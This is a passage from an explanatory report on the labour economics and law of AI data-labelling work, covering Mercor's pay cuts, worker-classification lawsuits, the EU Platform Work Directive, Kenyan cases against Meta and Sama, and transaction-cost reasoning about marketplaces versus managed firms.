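Nova's workers had less support as well as lower pay. Lindsay, a graphic designer in her fifties, told Dzieza that the job was exactly the same. The new Slack workspace had only two channels, no team leads and no private messages. When somebody emailed the support team, the message went to more than a thousand people, many of whom replied to everyone. Workers also complained on Mercor's Reddit forum, but the company's moderators quickly deleted their posts, so the workers set up two forums of their own.

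Mercor said in its email that Nova would provide steadier work and allow more hours each week, and it presented the $16 rate as a way to "offer greater earning stability". That could be a reasonable exchange if the extra hours appeared, but someone who had worked 30 hours a week on Musen would need to work more than 39 on Nova just to earn the same $630.

A Mercor spokesperson told Business Insider that the outlet's information was "inaccurate" but would not say which details were wrong. The company also said it had been open about the work being temporary and project-based. Ngo (2025) reports in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* that Foody said the same of Musen's job descriptions and onboarding materials. Meta declined to comment.

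This is a fair answer to anyone who thought Musen was a permanent job, but it does not explain why managers had told people to expect work until December, or why similar tasks now paid $5 an hour less. The public accounts do not show whether Meta had reduced what it paid Mercor, so it is unclear how much of the cut was Mercor's choice.

Mercor says that pay rates are fixed during a project, but contractors cannot rely on this if the company can close a project and reopen the same work under another name at a lower rate. One worker told Business Insider that an earlier project had also ended and returned in a similar form, for $10 an hour less. Mercor can propose new terms during a project too, and contractors who refuse them may keep their old terms or have their contracts paused or ended.

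The $16 rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. According to Dzieza, a supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively hire in those states, but that people already on the project could continue. Many stayed because they needed the money. One contractor told Business Insider that workers had wanted to boycott Nova but could not afford to.

### Why projects stop and start

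The pauses come partly from the way developers improve their models. Dzieza gives the example of a developer that finds its model weak at chemistry and orders data from a company like Mercor. Chemists produce a first batch, then stop while the developer tests its effect. The developer may then want more of the same data, a different kind of chemistry problem, or nothing. It may also place its next order with another supplier.

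Changes to the instructions can make the supplier's price too low. Suppose it has agreed to deliver 1,000 marking schemes and expects each to take four hours at $50 an hour, a total labour cost of $200,000. If new requirements raise the time to five hours, labour will cost $250,000. Unless the client pays more, the supplier has to cover the extra $50,000 itself, cut pay to $40 an hour, or press people to finish in four hours. Workers told Dzieza that Mercor often cut both pay and the time allowed as projects went on.

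Suppliers have limited power to resist, because only about half a dozen developers buy this data in bulk. The developers may not know what they will need next, or may be comparing prices without telling the supplier. But a supplier chooses how much of the resulting risk to pass on to its experts. It could keep key people on a retainer between batches, or guarantee a few days' pay when a project stops. It could include the cost of either in its price.

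### Which parts resemble a firm?

Companies that hire experts by the project are only partly marketplaces, although commentators often describe them that way. In *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*, gadallon calls Mercor a labour marketplace. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing pitch themselves as something like Uber for people who train AI.

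Mercor selects workers much as a firm does. It interviews them, checks their backgrounds and assigns them to projects, whereas most Mechanical Turk clients chose from whoever met their filters and accepted the task. Mercor also supervises workers as a firm would, and in some ways more closely than an ordinary office, since it takes screenshots of their computers, which few employers do even with lawyers. The client buys from Mercor and relies on it to organise the work and its review.

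Companies that hire experts by the project resemble marketplaces in their workers' legal status and in leaving workers with the risk of idle time. Mercor engages everyone on its work platform as an independent contractor and does not convert these contracts into employment. Contractors can usually choose their hours, up to a weekly limit and while tasks are available. Managed firms do not always protect workers from idle time, and workers at Sama have gone unpaid while waiting between projects. But salaried workers, such as those at the Argentine firm Alamo, are still paid on days when the client sends no work.

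Contractors also lack some of the advantages of a market. They cannot negotiate their rate at Mercor, often do not know who the client is, and are allowed to describe their work only in general terms. On Mechanical Turk, a good record carried over from one client to the next. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that the limits on what contractors can say about their work give AI developers power over prices, because people cannot use their experience to ask for higher pay.

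This mixture affects quality as well as pay. Reviewers and supervisors can correct mistakes that would go unnoticed on a marketplace, but a team that breaks up after each batch loses what it has learned about the client's rules. The senior employee who spoke to Dzieza described the frustration of training a thousand people and then having no work for them when a purchase fell through. If the client comes back two months later, the best of them may be working elsewhere.

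### Flexibility and who benefits from it

The companies have a good argument for hiring by the project, because a developer might need organic chemists for three weeks and architects for the next three, and no firm could keep every profession on its staff. If a firm employed chemists at $60 an hour but had work for them only a quarter of the time, each productive hour would cost $240 in wages. A contractor network avoids paying for idle time and could use some of the saving to pay higher rates.

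Project work also brings in people who would not take a full-time labelling job, such as a doctor with a few free evenings. Dzieza spoke to a playwright making $10,000 a month from it. People who joined Mercor early said it paid better than its competitors and gave them human supervisors they could ask for help.

Foody has said that Mercor pays an average of $95 an hour, compared with about $30 at Scale AI and Surge AI. Mercor's total payments suggest that most of its contractors earn much less than this rate implies. In October 2025, Mercor said that it managed over 30,000 contractors and paid them over $1.5 million a day. That is roughly $350 each per week, or less than four hours' work at $95 an hour, so the average contractor must have had few paid hours, a much lower rate, or both. Moneywise has since reported total payments of more than $2 million a day, but updating the average would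 require the number of contractors for the same period.

Critics object that the flexibility mainly benefits the company. Extra contractors cost it nothing while they wait, so it has little reason to stop recruiting when it has enough people. A large surplus of contractors gets each batch finished quickly but leaves less work for each person. Katya described colleagues dropping everything when tasks appeared in Slack, because a batch could run out while they were eating dinner. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, said she had shouted at her son while rushing to work enough hours before bed.

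Wilkins (2025), in *AI Companies Are Treating Their Workers Like Human Garbage*, sees Musen and Nova as a warning of how employers may treat other workers. The article relies on Business Insider's reporting, so it adds interpretation but no further evidence. In Dzieza's feature, the economist Daron Acemoglu compares these professionals to self-employed weavers who had to take factory jobs after weaving machines arrived. The machines replaced some of the weavers' skills, but they also allowed owners to organise the work so that weavers had less control over their time. He suggests that union-like organisations could stop companies from playing data workers off against each other. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits argue that the companies control people too closely to call them self-employed.

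How well the arrangement suits a worker depends heavily on whether they have another income. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes full-time employees earning extra money in the evenings, laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates who cannot find a job. A doctor with a hospital salary may not need the money from a cancelled project, but Katya lost her rent money when hers was cancelled. She eventually applied for a job in a coffee shop because it would at least give her regular hours.

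## Who is legally the employer?

Courts and labour authorities look mainly at how the work is done, so a contract that calls a labeller self-employed does not settle the question. Contractor networks can get better labels by timing people's tasks and returning their drafts, but these practices are also evidence that the company is an employer. A chemist who writes marking schemes by her own method and at her own price looks like a freelancer, but she looks much more like an employee once a supervisor sets the price and deadline and a program takes screenshots, even if her contract stays the same.

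Whether a worker is an employee or a contractor makes a large difference to labour costs. Suppose a US network pays a contractor $50 an hour for 30 hours of tasks and nothing for 5 hours of training. If the network employed the same person and paid that rate for all 35 hours, it would also owe payroll tax of 7.65%. Each hour of tasks would then cost $62.80, about a quarter more, before any benefits.

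### California's ABC test

California has one of the stricter tests. It treats a worker as an employee unless the company proves all three of the following, as King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, an article by a law firm that represents employees, explains:

- **A:** The worker is free from the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in practice.
- **B:** The work is outside the company's usual business.
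- **C:** The worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind as the work.

The table applies the test to three typical workers. The answers are predictions about how a court might reason, not rulings.

| Could the company prove it? | Marketplace worker | Managed firm's annotator | Network contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: free from control | Perhaps. Workers choose their tasks, but software may score and ban them | No. A team lead sets targets and corrects the work | Doubtful. Workers choose their hours, but the company times and reviews what they do |
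| B: outside the usual business | Arguable. The site can say that it runs a marketplace and does no labelling | No. Labelling is what the firm sells | Arguable if the network is really a recruiter, but not if it sells finished data |
| C: has an independent business | Only for some | No | Only for some, such as a consultant who already sells this kind of work |

A managed firm would fail on every part if it called its annotators contractors, which is one reason such firms usually employ them.

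An open marketplace could be ruled an employer even if it supervises workers lightly. Most people who outline pedestrians in their spare time have no labelling business of their own, so a company could pass the control part of the test and still fail part C. But the worker would first have to show who had hired them. Toloka's terms, for example, put the contract between the worker and the client, who may have bought only an hour of work. The client's business matters too, because a hospital that needs 500 scans labelled could argue much more easily than an AI developer that labelling is outside its usual business.

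Networks' best argument on part B is that they only find people for others. An HR Dive report on lawsuits over a data breach describes Mercor as a recruiting company whose contractors train other organisations' models. But Mercor also runs the projects and checks the results, which weakens the argument. The argument is even weaker for Scale AI, because labelled data is its main product.

California also keeps an older, more flexible test, called Borello, for some licensed professionals, including doctors and lawyers. The best-paid contractors may therefore have a weaker claim to be employees than the generalists. However, it is debatable whether a lawyer who writes marking schemes for a chatbot is practising law, and so whether Borello applies.

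### The cases against Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor

Scale AI has agreed to settle its main case, while those against Surge AI and Mercor rest on allegations.

In December 2024, Steve McKinney, a former worker on Outlier, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Scale AI, the staffing firm HireArt and several executives. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), he alleged that Scale AI had promised $25–40 an hour, then reduced or refused payment when a task exceeded its time limit. He also alleged that the company took screenshots of workers' computers and moved people to lower-paid projects without notice. Scale AI disputed the claims.

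King & Siegel report that the two sides agreed on $12.5 million through a mediator and that the court gave preliminary approval. The settlement can become final only after the judge considers any objections from the workers it covers. The fund is for people who did this work while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. If 10,000 people shared it equally, each would get $1,250 before lawyers' fees.

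Scale AI denied liability, so the settlement does not establish that its workers were employees. The law firm King & Siegel read the payment as a sign that companies like Scale AI would struggle to pass the ABC test. That is reasonable, but the law firm is looking for clients with similar claims, and companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial.

Other workers have brought separate claims against Scale AI, and some say it exposed them to disturbing material without enough psychological support. Gazetteer SF describes a suit by a woman who says she was a full-time employee and that the company's time-tracking software left out meetings and phone calls. If she is right, the company did not pay her for all her hours even though she was an employee. The US Department of Labor investigated Scale AI but dropped the matter, which does not decide the private claims.

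A proposed class action filed in a California state court on 20 May 2025 alleges that Surge AI deliberately misclassified its annotators and so denied them the minimum wage, overtime and breaks, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). In Clarkson Law Firm's *Clarkson Represents Surge AI Workers in Labor Law Class Action*, the plaintiff's lawyers also allege that Surge required unpaid training and gave workers little or no say over their projects, pay or deadlines. Under the ABC test, Surge would have to prove that its workers were independent contractors.

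The case against Mercor is the largest by number of workers. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports the allegation that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits. Mercor reported paying its contractors $1.5 million a day. If all of that had been ordinary US wages, the employer's payroll tax would have been about $115,000 a day. The real figure would be lower, because some of the contractors live in other countries.

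The plaintiff filed *White v. Mercor.io Corporation* on 8 May 2026 in a federal court in Texas, where California's test would not automatically apply. Under federal wage law, courts weigh several factors together to decide whether a worker depends economically on the company, so the outcome is harder to predict.

An arbitration clause could also prevent a general ruling on employment status. ClaimsHero, which signs people up for data-breach claims against Mercor, reports that Mercor's worker agreement requires disputes to go to private arbitration. If the clause covers employment status and a judge enforces it, thousands of contractors might have to argue the point individually. ClaimsHero has a commercial interest in claims against Mercor, but such clauses are common in the United States.

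### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive in October 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. If the facts indicate that a platform controls and directs someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee, though the platform can try to prove otherwise. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including regulation of employment status*, authorities can start this process themselves, so workers do not always have to risk losing their accounts by complaining.

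Unlike the ABC test, the directive has no fixed list of things the company must prove. Earlier drafts named specific signs of control, but the final text leaves much of the choice of criteria to member states, as *A window of opportunity at risk* explains. An Outlier contractor in Portugal could therefore have a different legal status from one doing the same tasks in Germany.

The directive also requires platforms to tell workers how automated systems monitor them and make decisions about them. A human must make or review decisions with major consequences, and only a human can decide to suspend or close an account. These rules also protect people who really are self-employed, which could make them more useful to marketplace workers than the presumption of employment. A worker like Juan, whose platform closed his account without explaining why, would have a right to a reason and a review if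 he worked in the EU. *A window of opportunity at risk* argues that the debate over national laws has focused too narrowly on legal status.

The directive's definition of a platform covers online work as well as the food delivery and taxi apps that dominate discussion of it. A platform must offer a service at least partly by electronic means and at a client's request, organise paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them.

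Contractor networks such as Outlier fit this definition well. A labelling marketplace that scores workers and decides which tasks they see would probably fit too, although a worker would still need evidence of control before the presumption applied. A site that only displays advertisements would not fit. Many managed firms would not fit either, if team leads hand out the work in an office, but their staff already have an employer. Workers a platform engages through a subcontractor should receive the same protection as those it engages directly.

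National laws have been slow to follow. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described limited progress across the EU in August, less than four months before the deadline. The known position in three countries was as follows:

| Country | Progress |
|---|---|
| Czech Republic | Published a draft law by August 2026, with the main provisions due to start on 1 January 2027, a month late |
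| Germany | Still drafting its law in May 2026 |
| Hungary | Had taken no steps when the law firm CMS described its position |

The Czech draft would require foreign platforms with workers in the country to register with the labour inspectorate. DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026) reports that Germany was considering whether to make platforms employ workers directly instead of through subcontractors. Germany has also tightened enforcement for delivery platforms, but Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) notes that this measure does not deal with employment status. The Hungarian entry comes from CMS's *From gig to guarantee*.

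Digital Policy Alert lists the directive as "implemented" on 2 December 2026, but that entry seems to record the deadline and does not show that every country has a law. A directive does not generally impose duties on private companies by itself, so where a government is late, a contractor usually still has to rely on the older national rules.

### The International Labour Organization's convention

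The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers all vote, adopted the first global treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Convention No. 193 covers pay, safety, social security, management by algorithm and the correct classification of workers. It applies to both employees and the self-employed (Eurofound, 2026), and Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the activities the treaty addresses.

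The vote did not bind any country. Governments must now decide whether to ratify the convention and put it into national law (Ius Laboris, *ILO adopts global standard on platform work*, 2026). ILO conventions normally enter into force a year after two countries ratify them, so on that timetable this one could not bind any country before June 2027. It would then bind only the countries that had ratified it, so a labeller elsewhere could not use it against a platform.

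### Meta, Sama and the Kenyan courts

Annotators at a managed firm have an employer, but the client may have more money and more say over the work. Former Facebook moderators in Nairobi have been trying to hold Meta responsible for the way it and Sama treated them. They decided which posts could stay online and did not label training data, but their cases matter for labelling because Meta bought their work from Sama in much the same way that an AI developer buys labels.

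Daniel Motaung sued Meta and Sama in May 2022. According to Conflict of Laws, his complaint mainly sought better mental health support. A larger case followed after Sama dismissed more than 180 moderators in January 2023 and closed its moderation centre. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* reports the workers' allegations that the companies were punishing them for organising and that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. It reports that Meta and Sama called the dismissals redundancies. Meta also argued that it had not employed the moderators and that a Kenyan court had no authority over a foreign company.

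The labour court rejected Meta's challenge to its jurisdiction in April 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in September 2024, DW reports. Neither decision found that Meta had broken the law.

In June 2023 a Kenyan judge, Byram Ongaya, went further and called Facebook the moderators' "true employer", according to *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) by Foxglove, a British campaign group that supports the workers. One reason was that the moderators reviewed posts in Facebook's own software, as Conflict of Laws explains. But the ruling was interim, and the court still has to decide the question in the main case. Mediation later that year failed. In December 2023 another judge found that Meta had not deliberately disobeyed an order about the moderators' pay.

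The main case was still unresolved in November 2026. Rulings due on 12 February did not arrive, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that in April the court ordered senior officials linked to Meta and its contractors to testify. The order moved the case forward but did not establish liability. Another 30 former moderators have sued for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026) reports that The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, wants compensation for the workers and tighter rules for outsourcing.

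Sama is now closing. It announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi in April 2026 after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). By November it was winding down and selling its assets, Perrigo reports in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026). Meta's liability now matters much more to the moderators, because about 185 of them are seeking $1.6 billion and a company in liquidation may be unable to pay even a small part of that.

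If the reasoning about software is upheld at a full trial, it could apply to some labelling work in Kenya. The closest parallel is UHRS, Microsoft's own platform, which its vendors' workers use. An annotator who uses the supplier's tools and takes questions to a team lead would have a weaker case against the client. Clients who meet annotators every week and correct their work may get better labels, but they also make it harder to argue that someone else was in charge. A Kenyan judgment would not settle the matter in other countries, where courts would apply their own tests.

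### How companies may respond

The most direct response is to hire the workers. WorkWhile, a San Francisco company whose app fills shifts in workplaces such as warehouses and restaurants, agreed to make its California workers employees. Law360's *Gig Economy Company Agrees To Settlement Including Worker Reclassification* (2024) reports that the final judgment came in February 2024. The City of San Francisco had sued, arguing that WorkWhile treated workers as independent businesses when they often did the same jobs as its clients' employees. The company operated in 27 states, but the change covered only California.

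WorkWhile shows that a business built on short shifts can hire its workers as employees, although filling a warehouse shift is easier than finding steady work for an organic chemist. A contractor network under similar pressure might employ the reviewers and generalists it needs all year and keep using contractors for short specialist projects. So far, no network described here has done this.

Companies could also supervise less, though there is no good evidence that any labelling company has done so for legal reasons. Mercor's Nova project had less supervision than Musen, but it also paid less, so saving money is a simpler explanation. Less supervision would be a poor defence in California, because a company that stopped controlling its workers could still lose on part B or C of the test. It would probably help more under the EU directive, where control and direction trigger the presumption.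 Less supervision would probably make the labels worse, particularly for work that needs several rounds of correction.

Mercor has already avoided places with stricter rules, choosing not to recruit actively for Nova in states where the minimum wage was above the project's rate. Minimum wages do not normally apply to genuine contractors, so the policy may mean that Mercor took seriously the risk of its contractors being reclassified as employees. The policy also gave residents of those states fewer chances to get the work.

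Moving work abroad is harder to attribute to employment law. Most of the outsourcing firms that Fairwork mapped already used only workers in the Global South, where lower wages are enough to explain the choice. A company could avoid the EU directive by recruiting workers outside the EU, but not by moving its headquarters, because the directive covers work done in the EU wherever the platform is based. Recruiting elsewhere is easy for labelling street photographs but difficult for tasks that need a German tax adviser.

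Sama's closure is weak evidence that worker lawsuits drive clients away. The company blames lawsuits for its liquidation, but it had also lost a major contract. The redundancy announcement does not show that Meta left because of Kenyan labour law. In 2023, Meta replaced Sama as its moderation contractor with Majorel, which was also in Nairobi.

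## When should a client use a marketplace, and when a firm?

A marketplace suits small orders of simple work that the client can check itself, and orders that need opinions from many kinds of people. A managed firm suits larger orders and work whose rules are unfamiliar or likely to change. Economists have studied the choice between markets and firms since the 1930s, and their reasoning applies well to labelling.

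### Why anybody sets up a firm

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, argued that firms exist, even though prices can coordinate production without them, because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out the going price and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer instead makes one contract, under which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits. The employer can decide the details later, when it knows what it needs, so the arrangement is most useful when nobody can specify the work in advance.

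A client gains more from a team that will take new instructions partway through the project if it can't specify everything on the first day. This is usually the case when labelling street scenes, whereas the task of separating photographs of dogs from photographs of cats can be fully specified at the start.

Coase also explained why one giant firm doesn't do everything. Organising work tends to cost more, and managers tend to make more mistakes, when the tasks are less alike or are done in places further apart. A firm therefore grows until doing one more job internally costs as much as buying it on the market. On this reasoning, a client that needs ratings in 20 languages might do badly with a single firm that has to build a new team for each language.

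Taxes can also affect whether a firm does work itself or buys it on the market. Coase pointed out that a sales tax encourages firms to do more internally, because it applies to market purchases but not to the same work done inside a firm. Payroll taxes have the opposite effect, encouraging labelling companies to use contractors.

A client that hires a managed firm is still buying on a market, but it replaces thousands of small purchases with one large contract that someone has to negotiate and enforce. The same reasoning therefore applies when the client chooses between using an outside supplier and hiring its own labellers.

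### Knowledge that only one client needs

In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) distinguished generic assets from specific ones, which lose value when put to another use. In labelling, the main asset is what labellers know. A labeller who can trace an outline neatly can do it for any client, but detailed knowledge of one client's rules for surgical instruments is worth little elsewhere. Labellers often learn this on the job, so the knowledge may not exist when the client signs the contract.

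Many suppliers can bid for a new project, but after a few months only one has a trained team. Suppose the team has 20 annotators, and a rival would have to train 20 of its own for 40 hours each at $10 an hour. The rival would spend $8,000 on training, so the existing supplier could charge nearly that much extra for the next batch and still be cheaper. The supplier would also lose out if the client left, because it has trained people in rules that no other client uses.

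Williamson's theory predicts that clients will buy generic work on the open market and do work internally when the knowledge is specific and unexpected changes are frequent and costly. Long-term contracts with credible commitments on both sides are an intermediate option, and a labelling client could make such a commitment by guaranteeing a minimum order. Williamson cites reviews that counted more than 800 empirical tests of the theory by 2006 and found broad support. Those tests span many industries, so they are only indirect evidence about labelling.

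The client partly decides how specific the knowledge becomes. A client that uses standard categories and a common drawing tool can change suppliers more easily, though it may have to give up some precision.

### Why pay per item can spoil careful work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs in which the employer can measure some results better than others. A labeller, for instance, divides attention between volume, which anybody can count, and care, which is harder to see. In their model, pay is a fixed sum plus a rate for each measured result. With two results and independent measurement errors, the best contract maximises

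B − C − ½r(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²)

B is the value of the work to the client, and C is the worker's cost of effort. The pay rates for volume and care are α₁ and α₂, σ₁² and σ₂² show how unreliably volume and care are measured, and r is how strongly the worker dislikes risk. The last term is therefore the loss from making the worker's income depend on luck.

If the client can hardly measure care, σ₂² is very large and any reward for care costs too much, so α₂ should be zero. But if the worker finds a minute of either kind of attention equally tiring, any reward for volume alone will lead them to put all their attention into volume. When care matters enough, the best contract therefore pays a fixed wage, even if the client can count the items perfectly. This assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

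Paying per image can tempt workers to hurry, even when the client rejects every error. Suppose a client pays 10 cents an image. A careful worker takes a minute per image and gets 2% wrong, while a hurried one takes 30 seconds and gets 20% wrong. If the client pays for every image, the careful worker earns $6 an hour and the hurried one $12. If the client finds every error and refuses to pay for it, the careful worker earns $5.88 and the hurried one still earns $9.60. Each error would have to cost the worker about another 16 cents for the two to earn the same. On a marketplace, the threat of a ban or a lower approval rate can provide that extra penalty, but only if the client notices the errors.

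Payment per item therefore works best for labels that gold questions can test cheaply, and poorly for writing marking schemes or making difficult judgements. Holmstrom and Milgrom use their model to explain why a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a salary. However, a firm that pays a salary but dismisses people for missing a daily target recreates much of the same problem.

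The model also helps explain the close monitoring in contractor networks. When an employer can't measure performance well, it can restrict what else people do during working hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom expected people working from home to depend more on performance pay, because an employer can't easily restrict what they do there. Mercor's screenshots let it pay by the hour for work done at home, though they record workers' activity and can't show how much thought goes into the work.

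### A break-even example

Suppose a firm charges $5,000 to set up a project and $0.30 an item. A marketplace charges no setup fee and costs $0.50 an item, including the repeat labels needed to reach the same quality. The firm saves $0.20 on each item, so it recovers its setup fee after

5,000 / (0.50 − 0.30) = 25,000 items

For 10,000 items, the marketplace costs $5,000 and the firm $8,000. For 100,000, the marketplace costs $50,000 and the firm $35,000.

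If quality differs, the client also has to estimate what a wrong label costs it, including the time to find and correct the label or the harm it does to the model. If that cost is c, and the error rates are eₘ for the marketplace and e_f for the firm, the break-even point becomes

5,000 / (0.20 + c(eₘ − e_f))

| Marketplace errors | Firm errors | Cost of each error | Firm is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|---|
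| 5% | 5% | Any | 25,000 items |
| 10% | 5% | $2 | 16,667 items |
| 20% | 5% | $2 | 10,000 items |
| 10% | 5% | $20 | 4,167 items |
| 5% | 10% | $2 | 50,000 items |
| 5% | 15% | $2 | Never |

When errors are expensive, a small difference in quality matters more than the difference in price. If each error costs $20 and the firm's error rate is five percentage points lower, its accuracy saves the client $1 an item, which is five times the saving from its lower price.

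The break-even point is also lower for expensive items. If an outline costs $2.50 on a marketplace and $1 from a firm, the client recovers the same $5,000 setup fee after about 3,333 outlines. This may partly explain why Tseng and colleagues call the crowd the most cost-effective option, while the comparison on surgical images found firms cheaper.

The comparison should also include the client's own time. If running the project on a marketplace takes 40 more hours of an engineer's time at $50 an hour, that adds $2,000 to the marketplace's setup cost. At equal quality, the firm is then cheaper above 15,000 items. But a firm can also take up the client's time, and Tseng and colleagues found that vendors usually need more hands-on supervision than a crowd does. A client that doesn't answer a firm's questions will lose much of what it is paying for.

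### Speed, languages and lost knowledge

A marketplace job can start as soon as the client has designed the task and loaded the data. With a firm, the client first has to choose a supplier, agree a contract, arrange access to the tools and wait for the firm to assemble a team. Tseng and colleagues add that the firm's working hours may not overlap with the client's, which delays answers to questions. If a project has to finish within a week, these delays can rule out a new firm whatever it charges.

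Marketplaces also make it easier to reach people with different languages and backgrounds. A firm with offices in Kenya and Uganda can train excellent image annotators, but it can't readily supply 50 ordinary readers from each of ten countries. A marketplace may also struggle if the client sets too many conditions. Tseng and colleagues warn that finding enough qualified crowdworkers in time can be difficult, so a client should check how many suitable people are active before designing the project around them.

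A firm's main advantage for repeat orders is that the team remembers the rules. In the break-even example, suppose the client places three orders of 10,000 items. If the firm keeps the team together, it charges one setup fee and the three orders cost $14,000, compared with $15,000 on the marketplace. If the team disperses after each order and the firm charges for setup every time, the total rises to $24,000.

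The client could pay experienced annotators to wait between orders. If a replacement needs ten working days of paid training before producing usable work, paying an experienced annotator the same wage to wait is cheaper for gaps shorter than ten working days. A longer wait may still be worthwhile if newcomers make more mistakes even after training. Most clients cannot do this calculation without asking the supplier how many people from the last batch will be available for the next one.

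### Confidentiality and the Mercor breach

Bloomberg's project managers linked the choice of workforce closely to the sensitivity of the data. In their guide, Tseng and colleagues recommend the crowd for public data and allow vendors who have signed confidentiality agreements to see some private data. They say personal information and other legally restricted material should go only to the client's own employees. That last rule is stricter than much of the industry's practice. Muldoon and colleagues list secure offices among the services that outside firms sell.

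A breach at Mercor in March 2026 showed that a supplier can lose data even when its workers don't leak it. Hackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected and had acted promptly to contain the problem, as Nolan reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). Lapsus$, a gang known for extortion, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data. It published samples that seemed to include Slack messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

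The breach threatened clients as well as workers. It reportedly exposed clients' datasets and details of their secret projects, though this was unconfirmed. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

Contractors began suing Mercor at the start of April, and by 22 April they had filed at least seven proposed class actions, as Bindley reports in *USA* (2026). One covers more than 40,000 people. Mercor said it managed 30,000 contractors in 2025, so the larger figure may include people who only applied, whose data the company possibly also holds. Hausfeld, a law firm that is suing Mercor, refers to both candidates and contractors on its page *Mercor Data Breach*. The suits rest on allegations, and the lawyers have an interest in finding more claimants.

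Careful selection created part of this risk, because a company that interviews people on video, checks their backgrounds and records their screens collects far more about them than an open marketplace that asks for little more than an account. Prolific must likewise protect the data from its identity checks. The breach is weak evidence that contractor networks are less secure than other suppliers, since thousands of companies used the same library. But a supplier that works for several competing developers is an attractive target, because one break-in may reveal all their plans.

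Clients seem willing to accept that risk when the expertise is hard to find elsewhere. In July 2026, Mercor was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value nine months earlier. In *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, Dina (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among Mercor's customers, but says the company lost Meta as a client because of the breach.

### Scale AI after Meta's investment

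A supplier can also become unsuitable because of who owns it. When Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, Google decided to stop using the company, reportedly to keep Meta from seeing Google's data and learning its strategy and priorities. Other companies also ended their contracts, according to Silva. Google had reportedly paid Scale AI about $150 million a year, around a fifth of Scale AI's revenue.

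Scale AI told Silva that it "remains an independent company". A competitor of Meta could still reasonably leave, because labelling instructions reveal what a developer is trying to teach its models, and a confidentiality agreement is hard to enforce when nobody can tell whether information has leaked. The purchase also had a drawback for Meta that simply bringing the work in-house would not have had. Part of Scale AI's value came from serving many developers, and some of them left when Meta bought nearly half of the company.

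The same problem could arise with other suppliers, since Silva found that at least nine other data work companies had received investment from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. A client should therefore find out who owns a supplier before sending it confidential instructions, and reserve the right to end the contract if the ownership changes.

Using two firms gives a client some protection, because a second trained team can take over if the first firm fails, raises its price or joins a competitor. In the break-even example, the second firm adds another $5,000 setup fee, which moves the break-even point to 50,000 items. An order of 100,000 items would cost $40,000 with two firms, $35,000 with one and $50,000 through the marketplace.

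### The client's power over its suppliers

Large clients depend on any one supplier much less than the supplier depends on them. Silva counted at least 30 intermediaries for SOMO, an organisation that studies multinational companies. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each, so some must work for more than one of the three. The count relies on public information and probably misses some relationships.

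Google decided to leave Appen a year after the US raters' pay rose from $10 to $14.50 an hour. The timing doesn't show that the pay rise caused the decision, and Google said it wanted to improve efficiency. Google had other suppliers to take over the work, but Appen had to cut its costs by $13.5 million.

Clients can also use this power without leaving. Muldoon and colleagues describe how a client may divide its work among several firms, rank them and reward the best. This can improve quality if the ranking measures what matters. If it measures only speed and a simple accuracy score, Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument applies to firms as well as individual workers, and the firms will neglect whatever the client doesn't measure.

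A client can easily overuse its bargaining power. Suppose a new supplier charges two cents less per item but $5,000 for setup. The client would need to order more than 250,000 items before switching saves money, even if the new team makes no more mistakes than the old one. Forcing the current supplier to match the lower price may be no better, because the supplier could recover the money by cutting training or the time allowed for each item.

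### In-house teams

An in-house team suits labelling work whose rules change often and which requires knowledge that few outsiders have, the conditions under which Williamson argues for doing work internally. Muldoon and colleagues note that in-house labellers can build closer relationships with the engineers and learn more about the project. The disadvantage is the cost of employing people in rich countries. An employee who costs $30 an hour and produces 60 labels an hour costs $0.50 a label when fully occupied, but $1 a label if there is only enough work to fill half their time.

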